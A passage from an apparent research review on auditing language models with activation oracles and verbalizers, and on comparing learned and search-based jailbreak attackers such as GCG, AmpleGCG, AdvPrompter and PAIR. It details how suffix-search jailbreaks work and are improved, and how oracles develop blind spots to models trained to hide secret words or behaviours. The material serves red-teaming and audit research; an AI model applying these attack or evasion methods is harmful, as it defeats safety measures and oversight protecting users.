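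$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2\big],$$

where $R$ is the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The result resembles an SAE whose code is a few paragraphs of English. Unlike an oracle, it describes the activation without being asked a particular question.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect match. They first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and this training gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

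The objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code like the one in the digit example. The initial summaries and a penalty on large changes to the verbalizer help keep the descriptions readable. The descriptions still contain false details. For example, one might correctly identify a passage's topic as a historical dynasty but name a king the passage doesn't mention. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

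As with an SAE, a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the description is correct, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. In another case, the descriptions suggested that the model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse and modified the activation accordingly, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

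### How training can create a blind spot

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model under investigation can make the oracle worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained one oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and others on activations from the word-hiding models. All the oracles had the same training recipe and questions, and only the source of the activations differed.

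The effect was clearest for models fine-tuned only on the word game and willing to give hints. For these models, the table shows how often each oracle named the hidden word, as a percentage averaged over the five words.

| What the word-hiding model was doing | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracle trained on a model with a different word | Oracle trained on a model with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
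| Giving a hint | 94 | 71 | 35 |
| Responding to a request to think of the word silently | 82 | 51 | 18 |
| Responding to a demand to reveal the word | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Processing a fixed, neutral reply | 68 | 4 | 0 |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On hints, the oracle scored 23 percentage points lower after training on any word-hiding model, and another 36 points lower if that model hid the same word. With the fixed reply, nearly all of the loss occurred regardless of which word the training model hid.

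A further test used a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". On hints, the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a probability of 0.011, while the oracle trained on a "moon" model gave it 0.069. For "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave 0.239 and the "moon" oracle gave 0.143. Both oracles were reading the same model, so the blind spot depended on the oracle's training.

Bersia and Gaintseva used three methods to find out whether the word was missing from the oracle or present but unreported.

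- **Probes.** Trained on activations near the end of the oracle, these identified which of the five words the model was hiding about 93% of the time on hints, where guessing would give 20%. The figure was about the same for all the oracles.
- **The logit lens.** On hints from the "leaf" model, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 among all possible tokens in the oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B and 8,788 in the one trained on a "leaf" model. In the oracles trained on other words, it ranked between 15 and 367.
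- **Ablation.** The researchers removed the weight changes that oracle training had made, six layers at a time. Without the changes in layers 18 to 23, the probability of the correct word rose to between 1.5 and 3 times its previous value.

The probe result is not conclusive. The probes used activations averaged over the oracle's own answer, so they might succeed even if the answer was consistently wrong. If an oracle always answered "tree" for the "leaf" model, a probe could identify that model from the word "tree". The probes could also have recognized each fine-tuned model by some other feature, since activations from the same models appeared in both their training and test data. The ablation is better evidence, because removing part of the oracle's training made the correct word more likely without supplying new information about that word. But the ablation used only 20 hints per word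 and didn't restore the probability to its level in the oracle trained on the original model.

The effect was weaker in other conditions. When half of a model's fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, the three oracles scored 78%, 73% and 66% on hints. With stricter models, which had also learned to refuse attempts to extract the word, they scored about 44%, 39% and 37%. For two of the five words, the oracle trained on the same word did at least as well as those trained on different words. Even the oracle trained on the original model struggled with the strict models, which left less room for a large drop.

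Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found a similar blind spot with different models and behaviours. They trained one oracle on a model that favoured Italian food and another on a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle was poor at detecting the behaviour of the model it was trained on, even in models that had acquired that behaviour through a different training method. But it could detect the other behaviour about as well as an oracle trained on a neutral model.

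They suggest that this happens because the behaviour leaves a trace in all the activations used for training, but none of the correct answers mention it. If the question is whether a film review is positive, an answer that mentions Italian food is always wrong, so the oracle learns to ignore that part of the activation. An oracle trained on a neutral model is not exposed to the trace, so it doesn't learn to ignore it.

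This is a serious problem for auditing, because the usual tests are unlikely to reveal it. Researchers typically train an oracle on a clean model, then test it on a copy with a planted behaviour. If a real model learned a bad behaviour during pretraining, there may be no clean version to train the oracle on. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend also testing oracles on the exact models they were trained on. They note that their experiments are a worst case, because the training models expressed the behaviours fully.

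The oracle's confidence may not reveal the problem either. On hints from the "leaf" model, the oracle trained on that word gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, but gave "leaf" an average of only 0.28. With the strict models, the oracles trained on word-hiding models were generally more confident but less accurate than the one trained on the original Qwen3-8B.

### Retrieval without training

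*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tests whether a trained reader is needed. Its system, HARP, gives a language model agent a searchable index of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents. Each activation is stored with the text around it. To find the main concepts in an activation $a$, the agent repeats five steps.

1. Retrieve the stored activations most similar to $a$ and read their texts.
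2. Form a hypothesis about what the texts share, such as music.
3. Average the activations that fit the hypothesis, sometimes subtracting the average of some that don't, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $u$ for the concept.
4. Remove that direction from the activation by computing $a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$.
5. Search again with $a'$. If music no longer dominates the results, accept the concept and look for the next one. Otherwise, revise the hypothesis or the direction.

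The agent can also remove several directions at once if one isn't enough. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a public activation oracle and public SAEs, all reading Google's Gemma-2-9B models. On Wikipedia passages and summaries of US Congress bills, HARP's lists of concepts covered up to 1.6 times as much of the content as the oracle's and 1.9 times as much as the SAEs'. The table gives results for three other tasks.

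| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts only (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Inferring the user's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Guessing the hidden word | 73% | 80% | 51% |

The SAEs came last on every task, which is consistent with the planted-rule experiments of Zhong and colleagues, where SAEs also didn't help. In the table, HARP beats the oracle by the most on closely related texts. For the concept JSON, one such text would be code that handles data without mentioning JSON. But the test set had only 48 of these texts, spread over ten concepts.

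Only the search for main concepts used the full loop. For hidden words, the agent ran a single search and guessed from the results. For named concepts, it wrote 25 pairs of sentences with and without the concept, averaged the differences between their activations, and used the resulting direction to score every test case. This is effectively a linear probe, which takes little compute, so the detection result is evidence that a simple probe can beat an oracle, not that case-by-case reasoning can.

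Balasubramanian and Feizi describe SAEs and oracles as lossy databases. In their view, training compresses a fixed collection of activations and texts into a dictionary or a set of weights, and may lose concepts that were rare in the collection. HARP instead keeps the whole collection and searches it for each question. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained tools don't yet extract significant insights beyond what retrieval from their training data could provide.

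The experiments support this only indirectly, because HARP's index didn't contain the data used to train the SAEs or the oracle. HARP also relies on GPT-4o-mini, a trained model, to interpret the retrieved texts. A more direct test would index the oracle's own training data and check whether retrieval reproduces the oracle's answers. The oracle's lead on hidden words suggests that it may sometimes add something beyond retrieval, though a single search recovered most of its performance.

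HARP's index also had a coverage gap. It initially contained so little legal text that searches for the congressional bills found nothing close to their subject matter. Adding a small set of legal documents, none from the test set, restored good performance, whereas an SAE or oracle would have needed retraining. Working afresh on each case didn't protect HARP from the gap, because it searched the same incomplete index every time. The researchers could fix the gap because they knew the test contained bills, but an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour might not know which documents were missing.

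### Hallucination, vagueness and attempted repairs

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested public oracles for Qwen3 and found that their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong. When asked for specifics, the oracles confidently made things up. Many apparent successes could be explained more simply by text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs what the target model was reading and answers from that text, without detecting anything deeper in the activation. Oracles can do this because much of their training consists of predicting nearby text. A forum version, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports some signal on tasks close to the training data but little practical benefit on the safety tasks.

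*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the poor results come from how researchers score the answers. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything, but the relative probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" separated the cases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83.

They also tried to improve the training. Their most effective change was a new set of questions, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote by splitting a model's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but answerable from its activations. The researchers also supplied activations from five layers at once, used more text written by the target model, and doubled the strength with which they added activations to the oracle.

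Together, these changes raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Specificity improved from 0.076 to 0.205. The score for avoiding hallucinations fell at first, perhaps because specific claims are easier to fault, but then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% with the later changes. Bauer and colleagues still call the capability gain marginal and say the oracles hallucinate frequently. Oracles trained further on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Reinforcement learning improved some scores and worsened others, partly because AI judges couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad.

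Using more computation on each case also helped. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each hidden-word question and kept a guess only if at least eight agreed. Without this filter, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. With it, the oracle answered only 19.4% of the questions but was right on 94.3% of those. Per 100 questions, the filter cut wrong answers from about 53 to 1, but also cut correct answers from about 47 to 18. It can catch errors that vary from sample to sample, but probably not the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found, because an oracle that assigns high probability to the wrong word will tend to repeat it.

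In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) split the oracle's job between two models. The first reconstructs the source text from an activation without seeing the question, and the second answers the question using only that reconstruction. An auditor can read the intermediate text to see where an error arose. They trained the first model to prefer reconstructions that preserved the general meaning, the details, and any names and numbers. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, their system scored 0.608 for recovering information when the reconstructing model was also Llama, compared with 0.423 for a standard activation oracle and 0.492 for the best other method.

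The same language model, Qwen3-32B, supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain could reflect its scoring biases. The share of highly repetitive outputs also grew from under 1% to 28% during training. But when a different judge scored outputs on unfamiliar medical summaries, the system's outputs contained invented patient names much less often than those of the older methods.

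Text inversion is also the system's explicit goal. This is useful if an auditor has the activations but not the text. If the auditor already has the text, an accurate copy adds little, and the test doesn't show whether the system can reveal information that the target model has but hasn't written.

### How fair are the comparisons?

Scores for these tools depend heavily on the test. Karvonen and colleagues reported 21% on the 20 hidden-word models, but Balasubramanian and Feizi reported 80% on the same models for one of the Karvonen team's oracles. The first test used activations from whole prompts, most of them demands for the secret word. The second used activations from a later layer, at a single token after a request for a hint. It also counted related words as correct, such as "music" for "song". HARP's score of 73% therefore can't be compared with the original 21%.

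The tools also had different training data. The SAEs learned from about a billion activations and the oracle from a million examples with questions or prediction tasks. HARP used far fewer activations than the SAEs, but its developers could add documents after seeing where it failed. They seem to have built its index from the original Gemma model, so it had the same advantage as an oracle trained on a clean model. HARP also subtracts the average activation before searching. If the index came from a model with a bad habit, this step would remove any part of the habit present in every activation, which might create a blind spot similar to the oracle's.

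AI judges scored the lists of concepts by how much of each document they covered, and decided which guesses at the hidden word were close enough. Scoring by coverage may favour HARP's specific descriptions over the short, generic labels attached to SAE entries.

The tools weren't given equal compute per question either. HARP could take up to 25 steps to find the concepts in one activation, while the oracle answered in one attempt. A fairer test would let the oracle answer repeatedly, as Bauer and colleagues did, and compare the tools' accuracy at equal compute. It would also count the compute used to train the oracle and the SAEs.

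## Comparisons of learned and search-based attackers

Attackers are easier to evaluate than tools that describe activations, because a tester can send an attack to the target model and see how it responds. Red teams use both search-based attackers, which work on each harmful request separately, and learned attackers, which apply what they learned in training to new requests. Their relative ranking depends heavily on how many attempts each gets and how the tester measures the resources each uses.

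### How search works on a single request

The best-known search-based attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. The attack is iterative and requires access to the target's weights.

1. Measure how unlikely the target is to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. This number is the loss.
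2. Use the gradient of the loss to find tokens in the suffix that seem worth replacing.
3. Try a random sample of the replacements on the target.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again.

If the phrase of agreement has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss for a request $x$ with suffix $q$ is

$$L(q) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The loss is only a stand-in for what the tester wants to know, which is whether the target complies. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that suffixes with a low loss often failed because the target was unlikely to produce the first token of the phrase. Once a reply has started as a refusal, it tends to continue as one. Suppose the phrase has ten tokens and the search has found two suffixes:

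| | Probability of the first token | Probability of each later token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 0.10 | 0.99 | 2.39 |
| Suffix B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.52 |

GCG selects suffix A because it has a lower loss than suffix B, but B is probably the better attack. With suffix A, the target model would begin its reply differently 90% of the time. The probabilities of later tokens are calculated with the earlier tokens already in place, so they don't help if the reply starts with a refusal.

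Liao and Sun kept every suffix that GCG tried, not just the one with the lowest loss. On 30 requests, this raised the success rate from 20% to 77% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and from 93% to 100% against Vicuna-7B, another open model. For 17 of the 30 requests to Llama-2, GCG had therefore found a working suffix and discarded it. Some of these successes may be mistakes by the automated judges, since the search produced so many candidates. But each request that succeeded had about 12,000 working suffixes on average, so they are unlikely to all be mistakes.

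### Training a model on the results of searches

Liao and Sun then used the working suffixes to train AmpleGCG, a learned attacker: a language model that writes such suffixes when given a request. They ran searches on 445 requests and kept the 318 for which they found suffixes that worked on both targets. AmpleGCG can produce 200 suffixes in about four seconds.

The table gives results for 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. In a shared search, GCG looks for one suffix that works on 25 training requests at once, and the tester reuses it on every new request.

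| Method | Suffixes tried per request | Success rate | Time for 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate searches | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG, separate searches, all candidates kept | about 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| GCG, shared search | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| GCG, shared search, best suffix from each step kept | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

The comparison is unfair to the separate searches because Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 test requests from those on which such searches had already failed. Separate searches that kept all candidates had succeeded on 77% of the 30 requests chosen at random.

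AmpleGCG generated working suffixes for nearly all of the requests where the searches had failed, so the searches must have stopped before finding the best suffixes. The model apparently learned patterns from the requests where the search had succeeded and applied them to the others.

A shared search is also a simple form of amortization, with one fixed answer for all requests. Much of the improvement over separate searches may therefore come from sharing information between requests, which doesn't require a trained attacker. With 257 suffixes each, AmpleGCG had a success rate of 99% and the shared search had 94%.

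*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trains an attacker without running full searches first. The method alternates between short searches and training. The partly trained attacker suggests tokens for a search, which finds better suffixes than the attacker would write alone, and the attacker then trains on those suffixes. Paulus and colleagues call this amortized optimization. The loss penalizes unnatural text, because a filter can easily detect GCG's gibberish. It also gives the most weight to the first tokens of the reply, so it would rank suffix B above suffix A in the earlier example.

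The trained attacker writes a suffix in one or two seconds, which Paulus and colleagues report is about 800 times as fast as earlier optimization-based methods. They also used the attacker to suggest candidates for AutoDAN, a search-based attack that produces readable text. This combination was about ten times as fast as AutoDAN alone and succeeded about as often or more often.

### When a learned attacker pays for itself

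These speed figures leave out the cost of training. GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries per step, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so one request needs 256,000 evaluations of the target. Liao and Sun used half as many candidates per step and twice as many steps against Llama-2, which gives the same total. Their searches on 445 requests therefore took about 114 million evaluations. If the trained attacker then tries 200 suffixes on each new request, the break-even formula gives

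$$n^* = \frac{445 \times 256{,}000}{256{,}000 - 200} \approx 445.$$

The learned attacker starts to save computation only after about 445 new requests, not counting the computation used to train it. For a tester interested only in Llama-2, including the searches against Vicuna, which took half as many steps, raises the figure to about 670. Checking every candidate suffix for success takes further computation. Training an attacker would save a great deal of computation for a team with several thousand requests to test, but a team with only 100 would use less by searching.

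AdvPrompter has a much lower break-even point. Training it against a target with seven billion parameters took about 16 hours on two GPUs, while an older method took roughly 20 minutes to search for each request. On equal hardware, training takes less total time than separate searches after about 50 requests. The break-even point is lower mainly because training uses short searches, which test about a fortieth as many candidates per token as AutoDAN.

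Both estimates assume that the target stays the same. As with monitors, frequent changes can require retraining before the attacker has paid for itself.

### One attempt or many

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvPrompter with shared suffixes from GCG and AutoDAN on new requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, 1 try | Vicuna-7B, 10 tries | Mistral-7B, 1 try | Mistral-7B, 10 tries |
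|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 33.4 | 87.5 | 54.3 | 96.1 |
| AutoDAN, shared suffix | 63.2 | 84.9 | 51.9 | 86.5 |
| GCG, shared suffix | 36.7 | 82.7 | 46.2 | 99.0 |

On Vicuna, AdvPrompter is the worst of the three with one try and the best with ten. To see why, let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds on request $i$. If attempts are independent, the expected success rate over $n$ requests with $k$ tries each is

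$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\big].$$

Suppose one attacker has a 30% chance of success on each try at any request, while another always succeeds on 60% of requests and never on the rest. With one try per request, their success rates are 30% and 60%. With ten tries, they are 97% and 60%. Extra tries help only on requests where the attacker's success is partly a matter of chance.

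With 257 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG broke more requests than the shared GCG search did. For each request it broke, however, the shared search found about 30 suffixes that worked, compared with 12 for AmpleGCG.

Neither shared attack is a per-instance method. Paulus and colleagues ran separate searches only on the training requests, because a suffix found for one request isn't meant to work on others. On those requests, one GCG suffix per request succeeded against Vicuna 99.1% of the time, compared with 93.3% for ten tries with AdvPrompter. A tester with few requests and plenty of time could run the same searches on new requests and might get better results than with the learned attacker. Against Llama-2, however, GCG's separate searches reached 23.7%, while a version of AdvPrompter first trained on attacks against another model reached 48.4% with ten tries.

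The choice of judge can also affect the ranking. The table counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of phrases typical of refusals. Paulus and colleagues also used a stricter judge based on GPT-4 and state that the order of the methods stayed the same, but their figures include one exception. With one try on Mistral, AdvPrompter scored higher than GCG under the phrase list (54.3% vs. 46.2%) but lower under the stricter judge (35.1% vs. 41.4%).

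### Success rates that include cost

Counting attempts ignores how much computation each one takes. One step of GCG requires a gradient and many evaluations of the target, whereas one step of PAIR requires a single rewritten prompt and a reply. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. It plots the success rate against the computation used so far, then records how much computation an attack needs to reach 50% success.

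The comparison covered GCG, PAIR and a set of templates that disguise a request in fixed ways. Each attack had ten steps for each of 200 harmful requests. In the table, the first number in each cell is the success rate after ten steps, and the second is the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate, in trillions of operations.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73%, 400 | 97%, 39 | 94%, 23 |
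| Qwen3-4B | 36%, not reached | 98%, 31 | 86%, 21 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 67%, 189 | 75%, 45 | 83%, 25 |

For the first two targets, PAIR has the highest success rate, but the templates reach 50% success with less computation. GCG does worst on both measures, though it ran for only ten steps, a fiftieth of its usual search.

The templates require no search or training because people worked out the disguises beforehand. Ehghaghi and colleagues count neither that labour nor the training of the language model that rewrites prompts for PAIR. They didn't test a learned attacker like AdvPrompter. To place one on the same scale, a tester would have to divide the compute used to train it among the requests it handles, so its position would depend on the number of requests.

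Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the target instead, because each call gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. If an attack on request $i$ succeeds after $K_i$ additional calls out of a maximum of $N$, its score is

$$Z_i = 1 - 0.2\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2,$$

and a failed attack scores zero. A success halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one at the end scores 0.80. Against the open model Mistral-7B, PAIR had an ordinary success rate of 31%, compared with 25% for a method that rewrites each request only once. With the discount, PAIR fell to 24.8% and the single rewrite stayed at 25%.

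This change in ranking depends on the penalty weight, which was 0.2. PAIR would have stayed ahead with any weight below about 0.19. Its discounted scores are exactly 80% of its ordinary scores for all three targets, so every success received the maximum penalty. Menon and Cheng explain that PAIR used its full budget of 20 steps each time. An attacker that stopped at the first success would have received a smaller discount.

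How much queries and computation matter depends on who is running the attack. A hostile user of a monitored service may care most about making few queries, to avoid detection. GCG's search needs the target's weights, so an attacker could run it on a private copy, where the operator would see none of the queries. A red team testing its own model has no reason to avoid detection and would usually care more about computation.

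### Goals that the attacker has not seen

AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter were trained and tested on different requests from the same collection. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from researchers at NVIDIA, also tests its attacker on new kinds of goals. Many of these goals, such as making a model produce hidden control characters that interfere with a user's terminal, are uncommon in content-safety data.

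The trained attacker that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goals used in training, compared with 34% for the same language model before training. On unseen kinds of goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% before training. Training therefore added 51 percentage points on familiar kinds of goals but only about 8 on new ones. Another trained version reached 38% on the new kinds, but it did not do best in validation, so 29% is a fairer estimate of what a tester could expect.

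A language model scored the familiar goals, while fixed programs checked the unseen ones for specific patterns. Those programs sometimes missed successful attacks, for example when the target wrote code in a language they did not recognize. For some unseen goals, the success rate was zero because the system that prepared instructions for the attacker had changed the goal's details. Part of the drop in success on unseen goals may therefore come from the measurement rather than the attacker.

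Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse on average than those from the trained attackers, as measured by how similar in meaning the attacks for each goal were. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also produced more diverse attacks, so success and diversity don't always conflict.

### How a reward for success can narrow attacks

Diversity matters because a red team wants to find many weaknesses, not one weakness many times. Several recent attackers, including NVIDIA's, learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same request, and each attack's reward $r_i$ is compared with the group's average:

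$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose a group has 16 attacks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Eight of them present the request as fiction, and three of these succeed. The other eight ask for the content in an unusual format, and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Adding these up gives

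$$\text{fiction: } 3(1.73) + 5(-0.58) \approx +2.3, \qquad \text{format: } 1(1.73) + 7(-0.58) \approx -2.3.$$

Overall, training pushes the attacker towards fiction and away from unusual formats, even though both sometimes work. The reward is the same for finding a new weakness as for repeating a known one. If the attacker later uses fiction every time and always succeeds, every $A_i$ in the group is zero, so nothing pushes it back towards other methods.

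In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in alternation. The attacker became effective, and its attacks also worked on models it had not trained against, but their diversity collapsed. Two recent techniques for keeping a model's outputs varied did not solve the problem.

### Tava's measurements of lost diversity

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the narrowing and measured how it developed. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. At each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests and received a reward only when an attack succeeded. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained to refuse attacks that had worked.

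To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. A separate model turned each attack into a vector representing its meaning. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average cosine distance between the attacks for request $b$ after update $u$. Attack diversity retention is

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

where update 0 is the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives a retention of 0.60.

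The table shows the final checks after 24 attacker updates. Success is the share of requests for which the first attack worked against the original defender.

| Run | Diversity retained | Retained after matching attack lengths | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

Attacks became longer during training, and longer texts tend to have vectors that are closer together. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the measured loss of diversity but doesn't eliminate it.

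The strategies used in successful attacks also changed. Attacks that presented a request as fiction or as a hypothetical made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three, while requests for an unusual format fell from 53% to 16%. The pattern varied between runs, with fictional and hypothetical attacks making up 79% of the final successes in one run and 32% in another.

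A shorter experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion. Diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value in two of the runs, and no run met Tava's criterion for reduced diversity at the checks after 8 or 16 updates. Tava decided to stop training after seeing results already below the threshold, which makes the reported uncertainty too small. All three runs also used the same 26 requests to measure diversity. The agreement between the runs is therefore good evidence of narrowing in this set-up, but weaker evidence that other attackers lose diversity to the same degree.

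### Where the narrowing starts

One possible explanation is that the defender blocks most strategies, leaving the attacker only a few that work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by comparing ordinary joint training with a run in which the defender never changed. A third run halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates.

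| Condition | Diversity retained after 12 updates | After 24 updates | Share of attacks that succeed after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Defender trained, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

The attacker narrowed even when the defender was frozen, so the effect doesn't require an adapting defender. It also narrowed earlier in that run, which suggests that training the defender delays the narrowing.

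Each condition had only one run, all with the same random seed, so the delay is less certain. The first two runs had identical settings for their first two updates, yet diversity after the second update was 0.92 in one and 1.07 in the other. But Tava's three earlier runs with a trained defender all retained at least 0.70 after 12 updates, well above the frozen run's 0.496. After 24 updates, the frozen and ordinary runs were too close to tell apart. The attacker with the lower learning rate kept more diversity but was less successful.

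Tava thinks the narrowing starts with the reward. In all 72 updates of the earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks they came from. In the new runs, attacks that most resembled a success from the previous update succeeded about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled a failure. Rewarding only success would reinforce such differences, much as in the example with 16 attacks. By the last few updates of the ordinary run, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words.

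This explanation fits the results, but Tava didn't change the reward or measure whether updates made particular successful attacks more likely. Some types of attack may also succeed more often because the attacker has had more practice with them. Tava did find evidence against some other explanations. The examples selected for training were about as diverse as those left out, and the attacker's attacks still became less varied when its updates were small.

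Results from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that adding another reward doesn't always keep attacks diverse. Their attacker also received rewards for following an assigned strategy and writing coherent prompts, but the diversity of its attacks still collapsed. Neither reward directly favours attacks that differ from the others.

### Training for diversity

One remedy is to add a reward for novelty. In the example with 16 attacks, fiction succeeded 37.5% of the time and unusual formats 12.5%, so a bonus of 0.25 for every attack with an unusual format would make the average rewards equal. But failed attacks would also receive the bonus, so a larger one could teach the attacker to write unusual prompts that don't work. If only successful attacks received the bonus, it would have to be 2 to make the averages equal, twice the reward for success itself.

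NVIDIA's researchers tried a novelty reward. In one configuration, the reward slightly lowered the attacker's success on familiar goals but raised it on unseen ones, and the successful attacks became more diverse than those of the untrained model. In the configuration that had worked best without the novelty reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. The researchers couldn't explain the collapse and lacked the computing power to try other weightings of the two rewards. They ran each configuration only once.

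The definition of novelty may also matter. The reward measured how much an attack differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model, not from the attacker's other recent attempts, so an attacker could in principle earn it by repeating one unusual attack. That did not happen in the configuration that worked, but rewarding attacks for differing from the attacker's recent ones would discourage repetition more directly.

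In 2024, Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks for differing from past ones, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the resulting attacks as effective and diverse. Another method, Rainbow Teaming, searches for attacks to fill a grid of attack styles and types of risk. The grid keeps styles separate, so a very successful style can't replace the others. But Paulus and colleagues note that the method can find only the styles and risks that people included in the grid.

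Testers can also seek diversity after training, when they sample from the attacker. Liao and Sun sampled suffixes from AmpleGCG with a method that penalizes similarity among the suffixes. Sampling 200 suffixes instead of 50 raised the success rate from 83% to 99%. Such sampling can make better use of what the attacker has learned, but it probably can't restore strategies that training has almost eliminated.

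### What a low success rate can show

A successful attack proves that the target has a weakness, if the judge labeled it correctly. A low success rate shows only that the attacker tested rarely succeeded with the requests and number of attempts it was given.

Testing with a single attacker can be misleading. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra safety training raised GCG's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 36% to 67% but lowered PAIR's from 98% to 75%. A tester who used only GCG might have called the original model fairly robust, although PAIR could break it on nearly every request.

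A learned attacker may have a low success rate only because the target has changed since the attacker was trained. Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna to refuse 2,000 prompts written by AdvPrompter. With six tries per request, AdvPrompter's success rate fell from 82% to 4%. When they trained the attacker again on the hardened model, it regained roughly a third of its original success. The hardened model was safer than before, but the 4% rate had greatly overstated the improvement. The same problem can arise in joint training if the defender learns to resist the few strategies that the attacker still uses.

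Before relying on a low attack success rate, a tester should retrain the attacker on the current target and check that its attacks still vary. A broad set of failed attacks is better evidence of robustness than thousands of versions of the same attack. Testing kinds of goals the attacker wasn't trained on would also help, since NVIDIA's attacker was much weaker on those.

The most likely problems with a search are a budget that is too small and a poor objective. If the success rate is still rising when the search ends, a longer search would probably find more attacks. If it has levelled off, the tester can try other starting points or a different kind of search, and can check whether discarded candidates would have worked, as Liao and Sun did. Even a thorough automated search can miss attacks that people find. Nasr and colleagues adapted their optimization to each of 12 defences and achieved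 success rates above 90% against most of them. But on a subset where automated search succeeded 69% of the time, human testers collectively succeeded every time.

A low attack success rate is stronger evidence that a target is robust when the same attacker, with the same budget, has done well against similar targets, because the attacker is then less likely to be weak or faulty. If learned attackers, searches and people all adapt to the target and still fail, ordinary attackers with similar resources may also struggle with the same kinds of requests.

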